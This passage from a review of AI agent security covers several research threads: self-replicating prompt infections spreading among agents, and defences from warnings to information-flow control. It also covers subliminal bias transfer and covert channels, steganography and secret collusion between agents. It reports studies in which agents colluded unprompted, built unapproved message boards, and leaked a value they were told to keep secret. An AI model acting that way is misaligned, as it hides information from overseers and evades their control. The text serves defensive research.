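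Text that copies itself exactly keeps its payload, but filters can search for the repeated wording, as Cohen and colleagues did to catch the email worm. Text that agents retell is harder to match but may lose its payload along the way.

### Evidence from social networks

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, one post can reach thousands of agents, which seems ideal for spreading an infection. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation and filled it with posts by six agents. To spread there, a text had to infect an agent that read it among other posts, persist after that agent's context was cleared, and then lead the agent to write a post that infected the next one.

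Some posts infected a first agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but none infected a second. This was true even for a harmless payload and for agents with blank instruction files. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages. Other posts also influenced what they wrote, and their own versions of the infectious post were too diluted to infect other agents.

The researchers had limited success, and only when a program did the copying. When an agent ran the program, the program overwrote the agent's instruction file with the infected text. This version completed one hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, and did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test whether it could spread beyond one hop. It is partly a conventional computer worm, because once the agent has run the program, the spread no longer depends on the agent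 copying the text itself.

The team also searched about 1.4 million real Moltbook posts, published up to 18 March 2026. They removed a large spam campaign, which left 700,000 posts, and used keywords to narrow these to about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that about 2,000 of them, by about 400 authors, were attempts to spread something like a mind virus. The researchers then looked for later posts that shared links, phrases or meaning with these attempts.

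In nearly every case, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts. The largest example was an invitation for agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation. Seven accounts posting at regular intervals produced most of the traffic, and a few other agents followed the invitation. When the seven stopped, the activity soon died out, so the idea had spread no further than the agents they reached directly. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, but people had also taken an interest in it and may have told their agents to join.

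The search could find only public posts with recognisable wording, so it would have missed private messages, changes to agents' files and infections without obvious instructions. But an infection that spread widely through Moltbook's posts would have needed many agents to publish some version of it, and the researchers looked for similar meaning as well as identical words. The search is therefore fairly good evidence that no openly worded infection took hold there before mid-March 2026.

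This is hard to reconcile with *AgentWorm*'s projection that its worm would infect most of 40,000 connected agents. In its tests, an infected agent interacted with a new agent for up to 24 turns, while a post on a social network competes with everything else on the page. The paper acknowledges that the worm would spread more slowly in real channels. The 63% is better read as the risk when an agent deals directly with an infected agent than as a forecast for a public forum.

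### Warnings and cooperation

The easiest defence is a warning in the system prompt. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to the agents' instructions. In it, they warned that some agents carry ideas that spread themselves, and told the agents to refuse any request that asked them both to do something and to pass the request on. The four action payloads stopped spreading completely. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to clean its own instruction file.

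*AgentWorm* had much less success with warnings, which it took from advice that OpenClaw users had published. Without a warning, the attack succeeded 65% of the time against four of its five models. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, telling agents to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%, and a rule against changing their own instruction files at the request of others reduced it to 37%. The warnings usually failed because an agent read the warning and the malicious text in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed whichever was more concrete.

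The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. They used different models, and *AgentWorm*'s attack could arrive in a software package and try again after a refusal. The wording of the warnings may also matter. The one that worked describes the one feature every infection shares, the request to pass it on, while the others describe suspicious sources or forbidden changes. Nobody has tested the successful warning against *AgentWorm*'s attack.

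A warning can also make agents refuse legitimate requests to do something and pass it on, such as when a manager tells one helper to switch to a new file format and let the others know. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not measure how often warned agents refused such requests.

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured this kind of side effect for other defences. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to cause an explosion. They compared instructions to be wary with false memories of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. Each defence had a passive version, which covered only refusing, and an active version, which also covered warning other agents. In a separate test, they gave agents strange but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted.

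| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive false memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active false memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Instructions made the laboratory safer but the agents much less cooperative. With the active instruction, one version of GPT-4o accepted 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%. False memories did not reduce cooperation on average, and the active kind was at least as safe as the instructions. The results therefore show that a general order to be suspicious reduces cooperation, but not that security measures always do. One possible reason for the difference is that false memories give agents an example of a malicious request, while agents given only an order treat anything unusual as a threat.

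Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o mini had an explosion in half of its simulations with or without the passive false memory. GPT-3.5 became less safe with either instruction. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and willingness to follow odd requests is only a rough measure of teamwork. A false memory also adds a made-up event to an agent's history, which could confuse an agent or a person who later relies on that history.

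#### New variants

A warning that stops known texts might fail against texts written to get past it. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this by repeating their search against agents that had the warning. Over 15 generations, they tried more than 150 texts on Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond one hop, though one variant with subtler language about passing itself on infected the next agent about 5% of the time.

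The researchers argue that the warning should generalise to new variants, because every successful infection they could produce needed an explicit and central instruction to spread. Hiding this instruction from a warned agent also makes it easier for an infected agent to overlook. If a new variant did succeed, operators could easily revise the warning.

The search was weaker than the number of texts suggests. It normally scored each text on a batch of three trials, and a variant that works 5% of the time would succeed at least once in only 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of batches. The search could therefore have passed over many variants as good as the one it found. A 5% rate would be harmless in a small team, but if it held at later hops, it would not be harmless on a forum where one carrier reaches more than 20 susceptible agents. The search also covered only one model and did not start from known techniques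 for overriding a model's instructions.

A warning about explicit requests may also be useless against an infection that contains no request, such as the bias in *Thought Virus*. The evidence supports using a warning as an easy-to-add first layer of defense that stops ordinary infections on at least some models. It does not justify giving agents dangerous permissions on the assumption that the warning will work.

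### Controls outside the model

Operators can also label messages by source. When Papadopoulos and colleagues told agents that they were on a social network for agents, the infection rate fell substantially. This approach still depends on the model's judgement, as does the tagging that Lee and Tiwari found insufficient alone. Labelling also makes agents less inclined to trust useful messages from the same source.

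Other controls work even if the attack misleads the agent. *AgentWorm* tested two that OpenClaw already includes. One restricts the commands an agent can run, and it blocked every payload. But agents still saved the malicious text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, close to the rates without any protection. These agents didn't run the payload, but they could still infect agents that lacked the restriction.

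The other control runs an agent's tools in a sandbox, a temporary environment that the software discards after each session. Changes to the instruction file disappear with it, and the worm's success rate fell to zero on every measure. However, the agent can no longer improve its own instructions, so a person has to make any lasting change. A sandbox also does not stop an agent from reading a text and forwarding it within the same session. The email worm, for example, spread through stored messages without changing an instruction file.

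Hardly anyone seems to use these controls. *AgentWorm* examined OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub, collected in April 2026. Neither control was on in any of the 14 files from active deployments or the 36 backups of users' own settings. Of the 36 backups, 29 did restrict who could connect to the agent, but this does not help when the malicious text arrives in a conversation the agent is allowed to have. Finding no use in 50 files is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and people who publish their settings may not be typical. Inconvenience may be one reason people leave the controls off. One of the complaints *AgentWorm* found came from a user who reported losing 20 to 30 minutes a day to approving commands and relaxed the setting.

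Limiting which agents can contact each other slows an infection because each carrier can expose fewer agents. In *AgentWorm*'s model, if operators clean half of all carriers each cycle, an infection with the average success rate dies out when each agent has one contact per cycle but persists when each has two. Few useful teams could work with one contact per agent, so limiting contact is more practical between groups, such as between agents that read outside documents and agents that can make payments.

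#### Information-flow control

The strictest approach tracks where every piece of information came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called Fides in which ordinary software attaches two labels to all data. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything an agent derives from several sources inherits the stricter label. If one source is untrusted, the result is untrusted. If one document is open to Ann, Ben and Cara and another to Ben, Cara and Dan, a text based on both may go only to

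{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dan} = {Ben, Cara}.

Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending an email, the software checks the labels. It blocks the action if untrusted data influenced the decision or if a recipient is not on the list of readers. Making a text more persuasive doesn't help it pass this check, because its label depends on where it came from, not on whether the agent believes it.

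In its simplest form, this would make agents nearly useless, because an agent that read a single outside email would have untrusted data in its context and could take no consequential action afterwards. Fides therefore keeps untrusted content out of the main model's context. The main model receives only a name that stands for the content, and can use that name to have the software pass the content along. If a task requires reading the content, a separate model with no tools reads it and can return an answer in a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so an operator may decide to let the main model act on it.

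On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, Fides stopped every attack when suitable policies were on. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Because the basic agent was equally restricted, these gains do not measure how much security reduces task completion compared with an unrestricted agent. With the policies off, Fides's extra steps reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

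Costa and colleagues do not claim that their system stops every leak. It tracks the data itself, but someone who can see which tools an agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something about the data that led to those choices. The system does not track this indirect evidence because blocking it too would rule out most useful work.

Their tests also involve single agents, whereas in a group the labels must be passed along with the messages. Fides can allow untrusted text in the body of a message if a trusted request determined the recipient. An infection could therefore spread in the body, and would remain harmless only if the next agent's software still treated it as untrusted. In the annual-report example, the summariser's software would have to label the reader's notes untrusted because they came from an outside document, even though a fellow agent wrote them. One company can enforce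 this among its own agents, but separate owners would need to agree on the labels and trust each other to apply them.

Even with correct labels, the briefing could recommend the attacker's supplier. The isolated model that summarises the report might follow the instruction planted in it, and the software would let the summary through because the user asked for one. The labels would stop the agents from ordering from the supplier based on the report, but a person who trusted the briefing could still place the order.

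## Biases that pass through unrelated text

A subliminal bias is a preference that passes between models through text that does not mention it. Suppose the reader agent in the annual-report example has come to favour a certain supplier. Its notes on the report are accurate and do not mention suppliers, yet the planner that works from them begins to favour the same supplier. This is harder to notice than a briefing that recommends an attacker's supplier, because the briefing names the supplier and a reader can question the recommendation.

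This fits the broad definition of a covert channel because overseers cannot see the bias by reading the text, although the reader may not have intended to signal anything. It is not prompt infection, since the planner has not obeyed or copied an instruction, and it is not semantic drift, since the notes still mean what the report meant.

Whether a text is unrelated to a preference is partly a matter of judgement. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) count a text as related if it refers to the trait or is associated with it. By that standard, the number 33 is related to France because it is the country's telephone code.

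A bias can pass from one model to another when a developer trains the second on text the first wrote, or when the second reads that text in its context. The evidence for transfer through training is much stronger.

### Transfer through training

Cloud and colleagues took two copies of the same model and gave one, the teacher, a trait. They had the teacher respond to prompts unrelated to the trait, filtered the responses, and trained the other copy, the student, on what was left.

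In the main experiment, the teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, with a system prompt telling it to love owls. It continued lists of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 responses that contained only numbers and punctuation. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on these responses and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students showed no comparable shift when their teacher had no favourite animal or a different one. All ten animals and trees in the experiment produced a similar shift, though less consistently when students wrote stories or answered multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect.

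Harmful behaviour also transferred. Training GPT-4.1 to write insecure code makes it behave badly in many other ways, and Cloud and colleagues used such a model as a teacher. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. A student trained on these lists gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The rate was about 8% when the student was trained on the same teacher's reasoning about school mathematics problems, even though the researchers kept only correct solutions that a judge model rated harmless.

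Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated traits. One teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number lists cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which hold far more information than the text itself, while agents that exchange messages share only text.

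Another of their experiments compares training on a teacher's probabilities with training on its text alone. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned from its probabilities did the same 23.5% of the time. A student that learned from the text alone needed 50 times as many number lists, and its rate peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%. Text alone worked better for an ability the model already partly had. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 44% after it trained on 11,000 answers that a teacher good at this task had given to ordinary requests.

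### Why the models usually have to be related

In Cloud and colleagues' tests, number lists reliably transferred a preference only between models with the same starting point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly have the same starting point, influenced each other, but GPT-4.1 nano and the open model Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably influence each other. Dubiński and colleagues found that a Qwen teacher's skill at counting letters did not pass to Nemotron, a model from another family.

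A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the teacher takes a small training step ε·Δ_T toward its trait. For an input x, its outputs change by about ε·J(x)Δ_T, where the matrix J(x) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The student now takes one step to imitate those outputs. If training minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student moves in the direction

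Δ_S = 2ε · E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ_T],

where E is the average over all inputs. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ_S · Δ_T = 2ε · E[‖J(x)Δ_T‖²] ≥ 0.

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student moves toward the teacher's trait, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. If the models had started with different parameters, the student's step would mostly go toward closing the original gap between them, which is unrelated to the trait.

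The theorem covers one small training step on the teacher's complete, unfiltered outputs, while the experiments used many steps on filtered text. It also gives only the direction of movement, so it does not show whether the result would be noticeable. Using unrelated models does not guarantee safety either, because Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed preferences between model families with a modified method in *Phantom Transfer*.

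### How robust the training effect is

Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the details of training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its parameters. In their tests, the effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, but 12.9% of the time without it.

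*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that transfer does not require low-rank adaptation, at least when researchers bias the teacher by directly changing its internal activity. Nief and colleagues found no effect with Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers passed between copies of that model through paraphrased text. Whether a model picks up a bias can therefore depend on the kind of data used to transfer it.

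Paraphrasing is closer to language models' ordinary work than generating lists of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase existing texts, then strictly filtered the results for preserved meaning. Training a student model on these paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference still rose when the texts explicitly contradicted it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also passed through eight other kinds of training task, all tested with Qwen2.5-7B.

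The effect is well replicated, but its size is hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues say they do not know why it is strong in some settings and weak in others, and they have not established how much it matters for commercial models. The effect is relevant to agents mainly when a company trains its next model on transcripts of its current model's work, which would usually mean training on text from a closely related model.

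### Transfer through conversation

Agents normally read one another's messages without being trained on them. Cloud and colleagues tested this case by putting the owl teacher's number lists in the context of GPT-4.1 nano instead of training the model on them. The model's preferences did not reliably shift toward the teacher's, even when the context contained the whole dataset.

*Thought Virus* did find an effect, using a different method. The researchers first searched for three-digit numbers that made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to name a certain animal when its system prompt told it to love the number. They then put six copies of the model in a chain. The first had a system prompt telling it to love one of these numbers, and an instruction to get everyone to mention the number enthusiastically. The other five had an ordinary system prompt that told them to form their own opinions. After the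 conversation, the researchers asked each agent for its favourite animal 200 times. They excluded conversations in which an agent had mentioned the target animal, which were less than 1% of the total.

The experiment covered ten animals, with ten selected numbers for each, and repeated the conversations with random numbers as a control. The table shows how often agents named the animal after a conversation about a selected number, divided by how often they named it after one about a random number.

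| Position in the chain | Lion, average of ten numbers | Median of the ten animals' averages |
|---|---|---|
| First (instructed) | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Second | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Third | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Fourth | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The bias weakened quickly, but some of it probably reached the sixth agent, though not reliably. Three of the ten animals were still significantly more common there than with random numbers, while chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 significant results in ten such tests. Results were similar in a second topology, in which replies also travelled back up the chain to the first agent. The paper's headline figure of a sevenfold increase at the sixth agent is for the most effective of ten numbers, and the highest average increase there was 2.1-fold.

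The random numbers are an important control because talking about any number changed the answers. With a selected number, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as the unprompted model did, but only 20 times as often as it did with a random number. Random numbers alone must therefore have raised the rate about 21-fold.

These multiples are also relative to a very low base rate. The most effective number made the first agent name lions 1,386 times as often as the unprompted model did. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so the unprompted model named lions in at most 0.072% of its answers. The sixth agent's average was 3.1 times that rate, or at most about one answer in 450.

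#### Truthfulness

The researchers also tested whether the bias could make agents less truthful. They used a version of TruthfulQA with 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. They compared the ten numbers that had most improved the model's accuracy with the ten that had most reduced it, using a chain of three agents. On average, the first agent answered 71.8% of questions correctly with the good numbers and 70.8% with the bad ones. By the third agent, the gap was 0.4 points, or fewer than three questions.

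The gap was statistically significant at every position, but the conversation itself lowered accuracy far more than the choice of number did. The model scored 78.7% with a neutral system prompt and no conversation, so talking about any number lowered accuracy by roughly 4 to 8 points. The comparison is also between the best and worst numbers, with no random numbers in between, so it overstates how much a harmful number would lower accuracy compared with an ordinary one.

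#### What the conversations contained

In these experiments, the animal was hidden, but the first agent had an open instruction to spread the number. An agent that passes on such an instruction may be carrying an ordinary prompt infection with a subliminal bias attached. A monitor would probably notice agents that kept praising a three-digit number. *Thought Virus* describes the attack as evading filters and paraphrasing, but its experiments test neither defence.

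The effect in context has so far appeared only in small, older models. Llama-3.1-8B agents named several of the animals too rarely to count, so the researchers measured the probabilities the model gave those animals and found a similar pattern. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, examined the link between animals and numbers that might explain such results. The correlation was weak in Llama 3.1 (0.11 in the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.08 in the 70-billion one), and two small Qwen3 models showed no positive correlation. No experiment described here shows a bias passing through the context of agents exchanging ordinary work messages, as in the supplier example.

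### Finding a bias that is not in the words

A filter that searches messages for suspicious content would miss a subliminal bias because the messages contain none. When Cloud and colleagues asked a model to identify the hidden trait from the training data, it did no better than chance, and people who inspected the most common number lists could not reliably identify the trait either. In the *Thought Virus* conversations, a filter might flag the talk about numbers, but that talk would not reveal a bias toward lions.

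Some methods use a model to examine the data more closely. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) searches for a readable prompt that would account for a set of training data. In the standard experiment, this method reliably found prompts that named the teacher's trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) instead compares a model's internal activity before and after training, which can reveal the new behaviour. Both methods were designed for training data, and a handful of messages between agents would provide much less data.

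An operator can test for bias more directly by asking an agent the same questions before and after it has contact with another agent, and doing the same with a second copy that talks to an agent known to be unbiased. The second copy is necessary because any conversation can change the answers, as the random numbers did. The operator should ask the questions privately so that they do not influence the other agents. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) uses private questions to distinguish what agents tell a group from what they answer alone, although the false claim in that study spreads openly.

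The number of answers needed depends on the size of the shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each copy must give about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. For the owl experiment, where the rate rose from 12% to 60%, that is about 12. For the third agent on TruthfulQA, where accuracy differed by 0.4 points, it is nearly 190,000. Comparing the two copies question by question would reduce the second figure, but routine tests would still catch only large shifts.

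The operator also has to test for the right preference under the right conditions. The students that answered in French did so only after a woman's name, so a test without such names would have missed the behaviour. The student that favoured wolves would have looked almost normal without its usual system prompt. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of trained models sometimes detected a planted preference, but did worse when it appeared only after a trigger. Tests should therefore use the agent's real system prompt and cover the decisions that matter in its job, such as which supplier it recommends.

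If a test reveals a shift after a conversation, the operator can clear the agent's context and check its memory file for text from the exchange. A bias acquired in training stays in the model, and Cloud and colleagues leave open whether further training on clean data would remove it. Going back to an earlier version of the model is safer, but the developer can do so only if they have kept one, along with a record of where the training data came from.

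## What counts as a covert channel and when agents form one

A subliminal bias can pass between models that are not trying to communicate. Research on covert channels began with a different problem, in which a sender and a receiver cooperate and a third party wants to stop them or control what they tell each other.

### The confined program and the prisoners

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program has to read the data to do its job, but it must not pass the data on to the program's owner. The customer can see wrong answers but usually can't see a leak.

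Lampson listed several ways the program could leak data. It could store the data in a file that its owner reads later. It could also misuse a legitimate channel, such as the bill for the service, by letting the data influence the amount. A strict format for bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. He reserved the term "covert channel" for routes "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer. His rules were that the program should remember nothing between jobs, and that the customer should determine everything the program puts into the bill or adds to the computer's load.

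The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the second problem in 1984. Two prisoners in separate cells may exchange messages only if the warden can read them. They want to plan an escape, so they need to hide their plans in messages that look innocent to the warden. Simmons later summarised his result in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If each message carries extra bits that prove who sent it, the prisoners can use some of those bits for a hidden message without changing the visible one, but this weakens the proof. With 20 such bits, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing them. If the prisoners use 8 for the hidden message, 12 remain, and the forger's chance rises to one in 4,096.

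Lampson's program is forbidden to communicate with its owner about the data at all, while the prisoners may talk, but only about some subjects. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen uses "covert channel" only when the parties are forbidden to communicate, and calls hiding forbidden information in permitted messages "information hiding". Agents are usually in the prisoners' position, because they have to write to one another to do their jobs.

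### A definition for agents

The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) collects five definitions of a covert channel. Four describe the mechanism, such as the use of something that wasn't designed to carry data. Under the fifth, communication is covert if the security policy forbids it, so the same flow of information can be a covert channel under one policy and authorised under another. The current *covert channel* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, also requires a breach of policy and refers to two "cooperating entities".

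Neither requirement fully suits agents, because operators seldom write rules for everything agents might tell one another, and two agents can pass information without agreeing to cooperate. A definition for agents can instead start from what happens between them. A channel exists if one agent's actions carry information to another, so that the receiver would act differently if the sender had known something else. The channel is unsanctioned if the operators did not approve it for communication. It is covert if the overseers do not know about it or cannot read what it carries.

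| Case | Does information pass between the agents? | Is the channel unsanctioned? | Is it covert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable messages in an unapproved place | Yes | Yes | Only while the overseers do not know about it |
| Hidden message inside approved text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary wording with a private meaning | Yes | Only if the operators would not allow that information to pass | Yes, to anyone who does not know the meaning |
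| Parallel behaviour without a message | No | No | No |

#### Readable messages in an unapproved place

In the annual-report example, the reader could write the owners' lowest price, which it is not allowed to pass on, in a temporary file that the summariser also opens. This channel is covert only until someone finds the file, because anyone can read what it says. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in 2026 is a real example of readable messages in an unapproved place.

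Agents may use an unapproved channel simply to get their work done, so how serious the discovery is depends heavily on their intent, even though intent makes little difference to whether information got out. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a secret channel alongside the group's public one and did not tell them to collude. In one published exchange, an agent only tells its partner which task it will take, so that the two do not duplicate work.

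Nakamura and colleagues therefore also judge collusion by its effect on the group. A subset of agents colludes if

F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ,

where F is the group's score, x* is the set of choices the agents make in normal operation, x is the set that includes the subset's choices, and Δ is a threshold. If the group normally scores 100 and now scores 88, a threshold of 10 would count this as collusion. But the shortfall could also come from poor coordination, so the researchers also had a judge model read the conversations. Most of the nineteen models they tested showed some tendency to collude without a prompt to do so. Agents also often planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An overseer who found only the messages would overestimate the harm in such cases.

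#### Hidden messages inside approved text

The reader's other option is to signal the price through its choice of wording. This is steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent one. The classical definition requires the resulting text to be statistically indistinguishable from innocent text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this requires a known sample of innocent text. For language models, collecting one is circular, because someone would first have to know which texts contain nothing hidden.

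They compare instead how useful the text is to two readers. One knows the code, and the other is an equally capable outsider that does not. Let I be the improvement in a reader's performance when it sees the text. The steganographic gap is

Δ_steg = I_receiver − I_outsider.

Suppose the price is one of four figures. The notes raise the summariser's accuracy from 25% to 85%, a gain of 60 points, and an outsider's from 25% to 31%, a gain of 6. The 54-point gap is 90% of the summariser's gain, so 90% of the useful information was available only to the summariser. This result depends on how capable the outsider is and on the chosen task, since a test about the company's profits would show no gap.

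#### Ordinary wording with a private meaning

Once the reader and the summariser use "clean" for a profit without one-off payments, an equally capable newcomer learns less from the word than they do. The steganographic gap is therefore positive, and the word counts as steganographic under the definition Anwar and colleagues propose, even though nobody hid anything. The gap shows that an outsider is missing information, but it doesn't show the reason.

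The agents' intent affects what the operator should do next. Agents that were only saving space can explain the word when asked, and the operator can add it to a glossary. An agent that was concealing something might give a false explanation. But whether a leak has occurred depends on what the word conveys. If "clean" had come to indicate the forbidden price, the price would have leaked even if neither agent had meant to reveal it.

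#### Parallel behaviour without a message

Agents can also act alike because they think alike. If two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match, many choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models for this ability and compared them with people. They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

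CI = Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of players and m_j is how many chose option j. If seven of ten players choose one of four options and the other three players choose one each, CI is 42/90, or about 0.47. Random choice would give 0.25 on average.

When told simply to pick an answer, the main group of models agreed with one another more often than people did. Their advantage shrank when the task was to coordinate, and people did clearly better on one of the two sets of questions. Models from the same family agreed more than mixed groups. The models exchanged no messages in these games, so identical choices are weak evidence of a hidden message, particularly among agents that run on related models. An overseer can test for a message by changing what one agent sends and seeing whether the other's choice changes.

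Prices are a borderline case of a covert channel. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. They quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level, and a later test with GPT-5.2 gave similar results. The agents tended to respond to a low price by setting low prices for several periods. When the researchers inserted a passage about avoiding price wars into an agent's reasoning, that agent set higher prices.

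Each price influences the competitor, so information passes. But the firms want their agents to see competitors' prices, and anyone else can see them too, so the channel is sanctioned and overt. Customers still pay more because of how the agents respond to this public information, and a search for secret messages would not detect that harm.

### Why secrecy can pay

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) applied the prisoners' problem to language-model agents and described when secret collusion is worthwhile. They wrote an agent's objective as U = g + h, where g measures success at the main goal, such as the value of an investment portfolio, and h covers conditions on how the agent reaches it, such as not committing fraud. They assumed that collusion raises g whether or not it is secret, and that h falls only if someone catches the agents.

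Suppose honest work scores 10, collusion raises this to 14, and the penalty for being caught is 6. Open collusion then scores 8 and secret collusion 14. Secret collusion scores highest whenever collusion raises the score and being caught carries a penalty. Motwani and colleagues also conclude that honest work beats open collusion, but this is true only if the penalty exceeds the gain from colluding. With a penalty of 3, open collusion would score 11, so the agents could beat honest work without secrecy.

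The analysis so far assumes that secret collusion is never caught. If overseers instead discover it with probability d, it beats honest work only when the gain is greater than d times the penalty. In the example, the gain is 4 and the penalty is 6, so secret collusion beats honest work as long as the chance of discovery is below two thirds.

An objective that rewards results and penalises only the breaches that overseers notice is enough to produce a covert channel, even if no agent intends to deceive. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathew and colleagues (2025) observed collusion that arose from optimisation in this way. In some of their experiments, training changed the models. In others, the models stayed fixed while separate learner models read labelled examples and rewrote the agents' instructions. Dineen and colleagues asked whether a channel could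 also form between agents whose parameters and instructions never change.

### Measuring how much of a secret gets through

Dineen and colleagues had one agent, the sender, observe a secret and write or choose a message, from which a second agent, the receiver, guessed the secret. Suppose there are K equally likely secrets. Let q_S(m|s) be the probability that the sender uses message m when the secret is s, and q_R(s|m) the probability that the receiver guesses s after reading m. The share of secrets that the receiver recovers is

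J = (1/K) · Σ_s Σ_m q_S(m|s) · q_R(s|m).

A low J has two possible causes. The sender may use the same messages for different secrets, or the receiver may not have learned to tell the messages apart. To separate them, the researchers also calculate the best result that an ideal receiver could achieve if it knew exactly how the sender chooses:

V = (1/K) · Σ_m max_s q_S(m|s).

For each message, the ideal receiver guesses the secret that most often produces it. No actual receiver can do better on average, so J is never greater than V. Guessing without a useful message succeeds 1/K of the time.

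Take four secrets, numbered 1 to 4. A sender always uses message A for secret 1, B for secret 2, and C for both 3 and 4. An ideal receiver is right every time on A and B and half the time on C, so

V = (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 75%.

Suppose the actual receiver has learned only what A means and guesses at random after B or C. Then

J = (1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 ≈ 44%.

The receiver does better than the 25% expected by chance, so some information about the secret is getting through. It could gain another 31 percentage points by learning to interpret the messages it already gets. To gain the last 25 points, the sender would have to start distinguishing secrets 3 and 4.

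The difference between J and V matters for confidentiality because a secret may be exposed before the intended receiver can recover it. In their first experiment, the researchers worked out each sender's final usage after the game and applied it to messages from round four. This recovered the secret 9.7 percentage points more often than the receiver did at the time. Someone who kept the messages and later learned their meaning could recover secrets that had seemed safe.

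### Agents that learned to pass on a secret

In the first experiment, the sender saw one of four secret values, which it was instructed not to disclose. It then chose one of four ready-made summaries of the same public report. The receiver guessed the value, and both agents learned only whether the guess was correct. Each agent kept a history of its own rounds. They were instructed to maximise the team's score but did not know how it was calculated. After 24 rounds, six of nine pairings of models recovered the value more often than chance, and pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, recovered it 95% of the time.

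Learning a fixed code from such feedback is easy. Dineen and colleagues calculated that a receiver using simple trial and error would be right 71% of the time after 8 rounds and 99% after 24, if the sender never changed its usage. In a separate set of games, Sol pairs had reached only 54% after 8 rounds. It is therefore more surprising that the sender's choices came to depend on the secret consistently enough for the receiver to learn from them, despite the instruction to keep it confidential.

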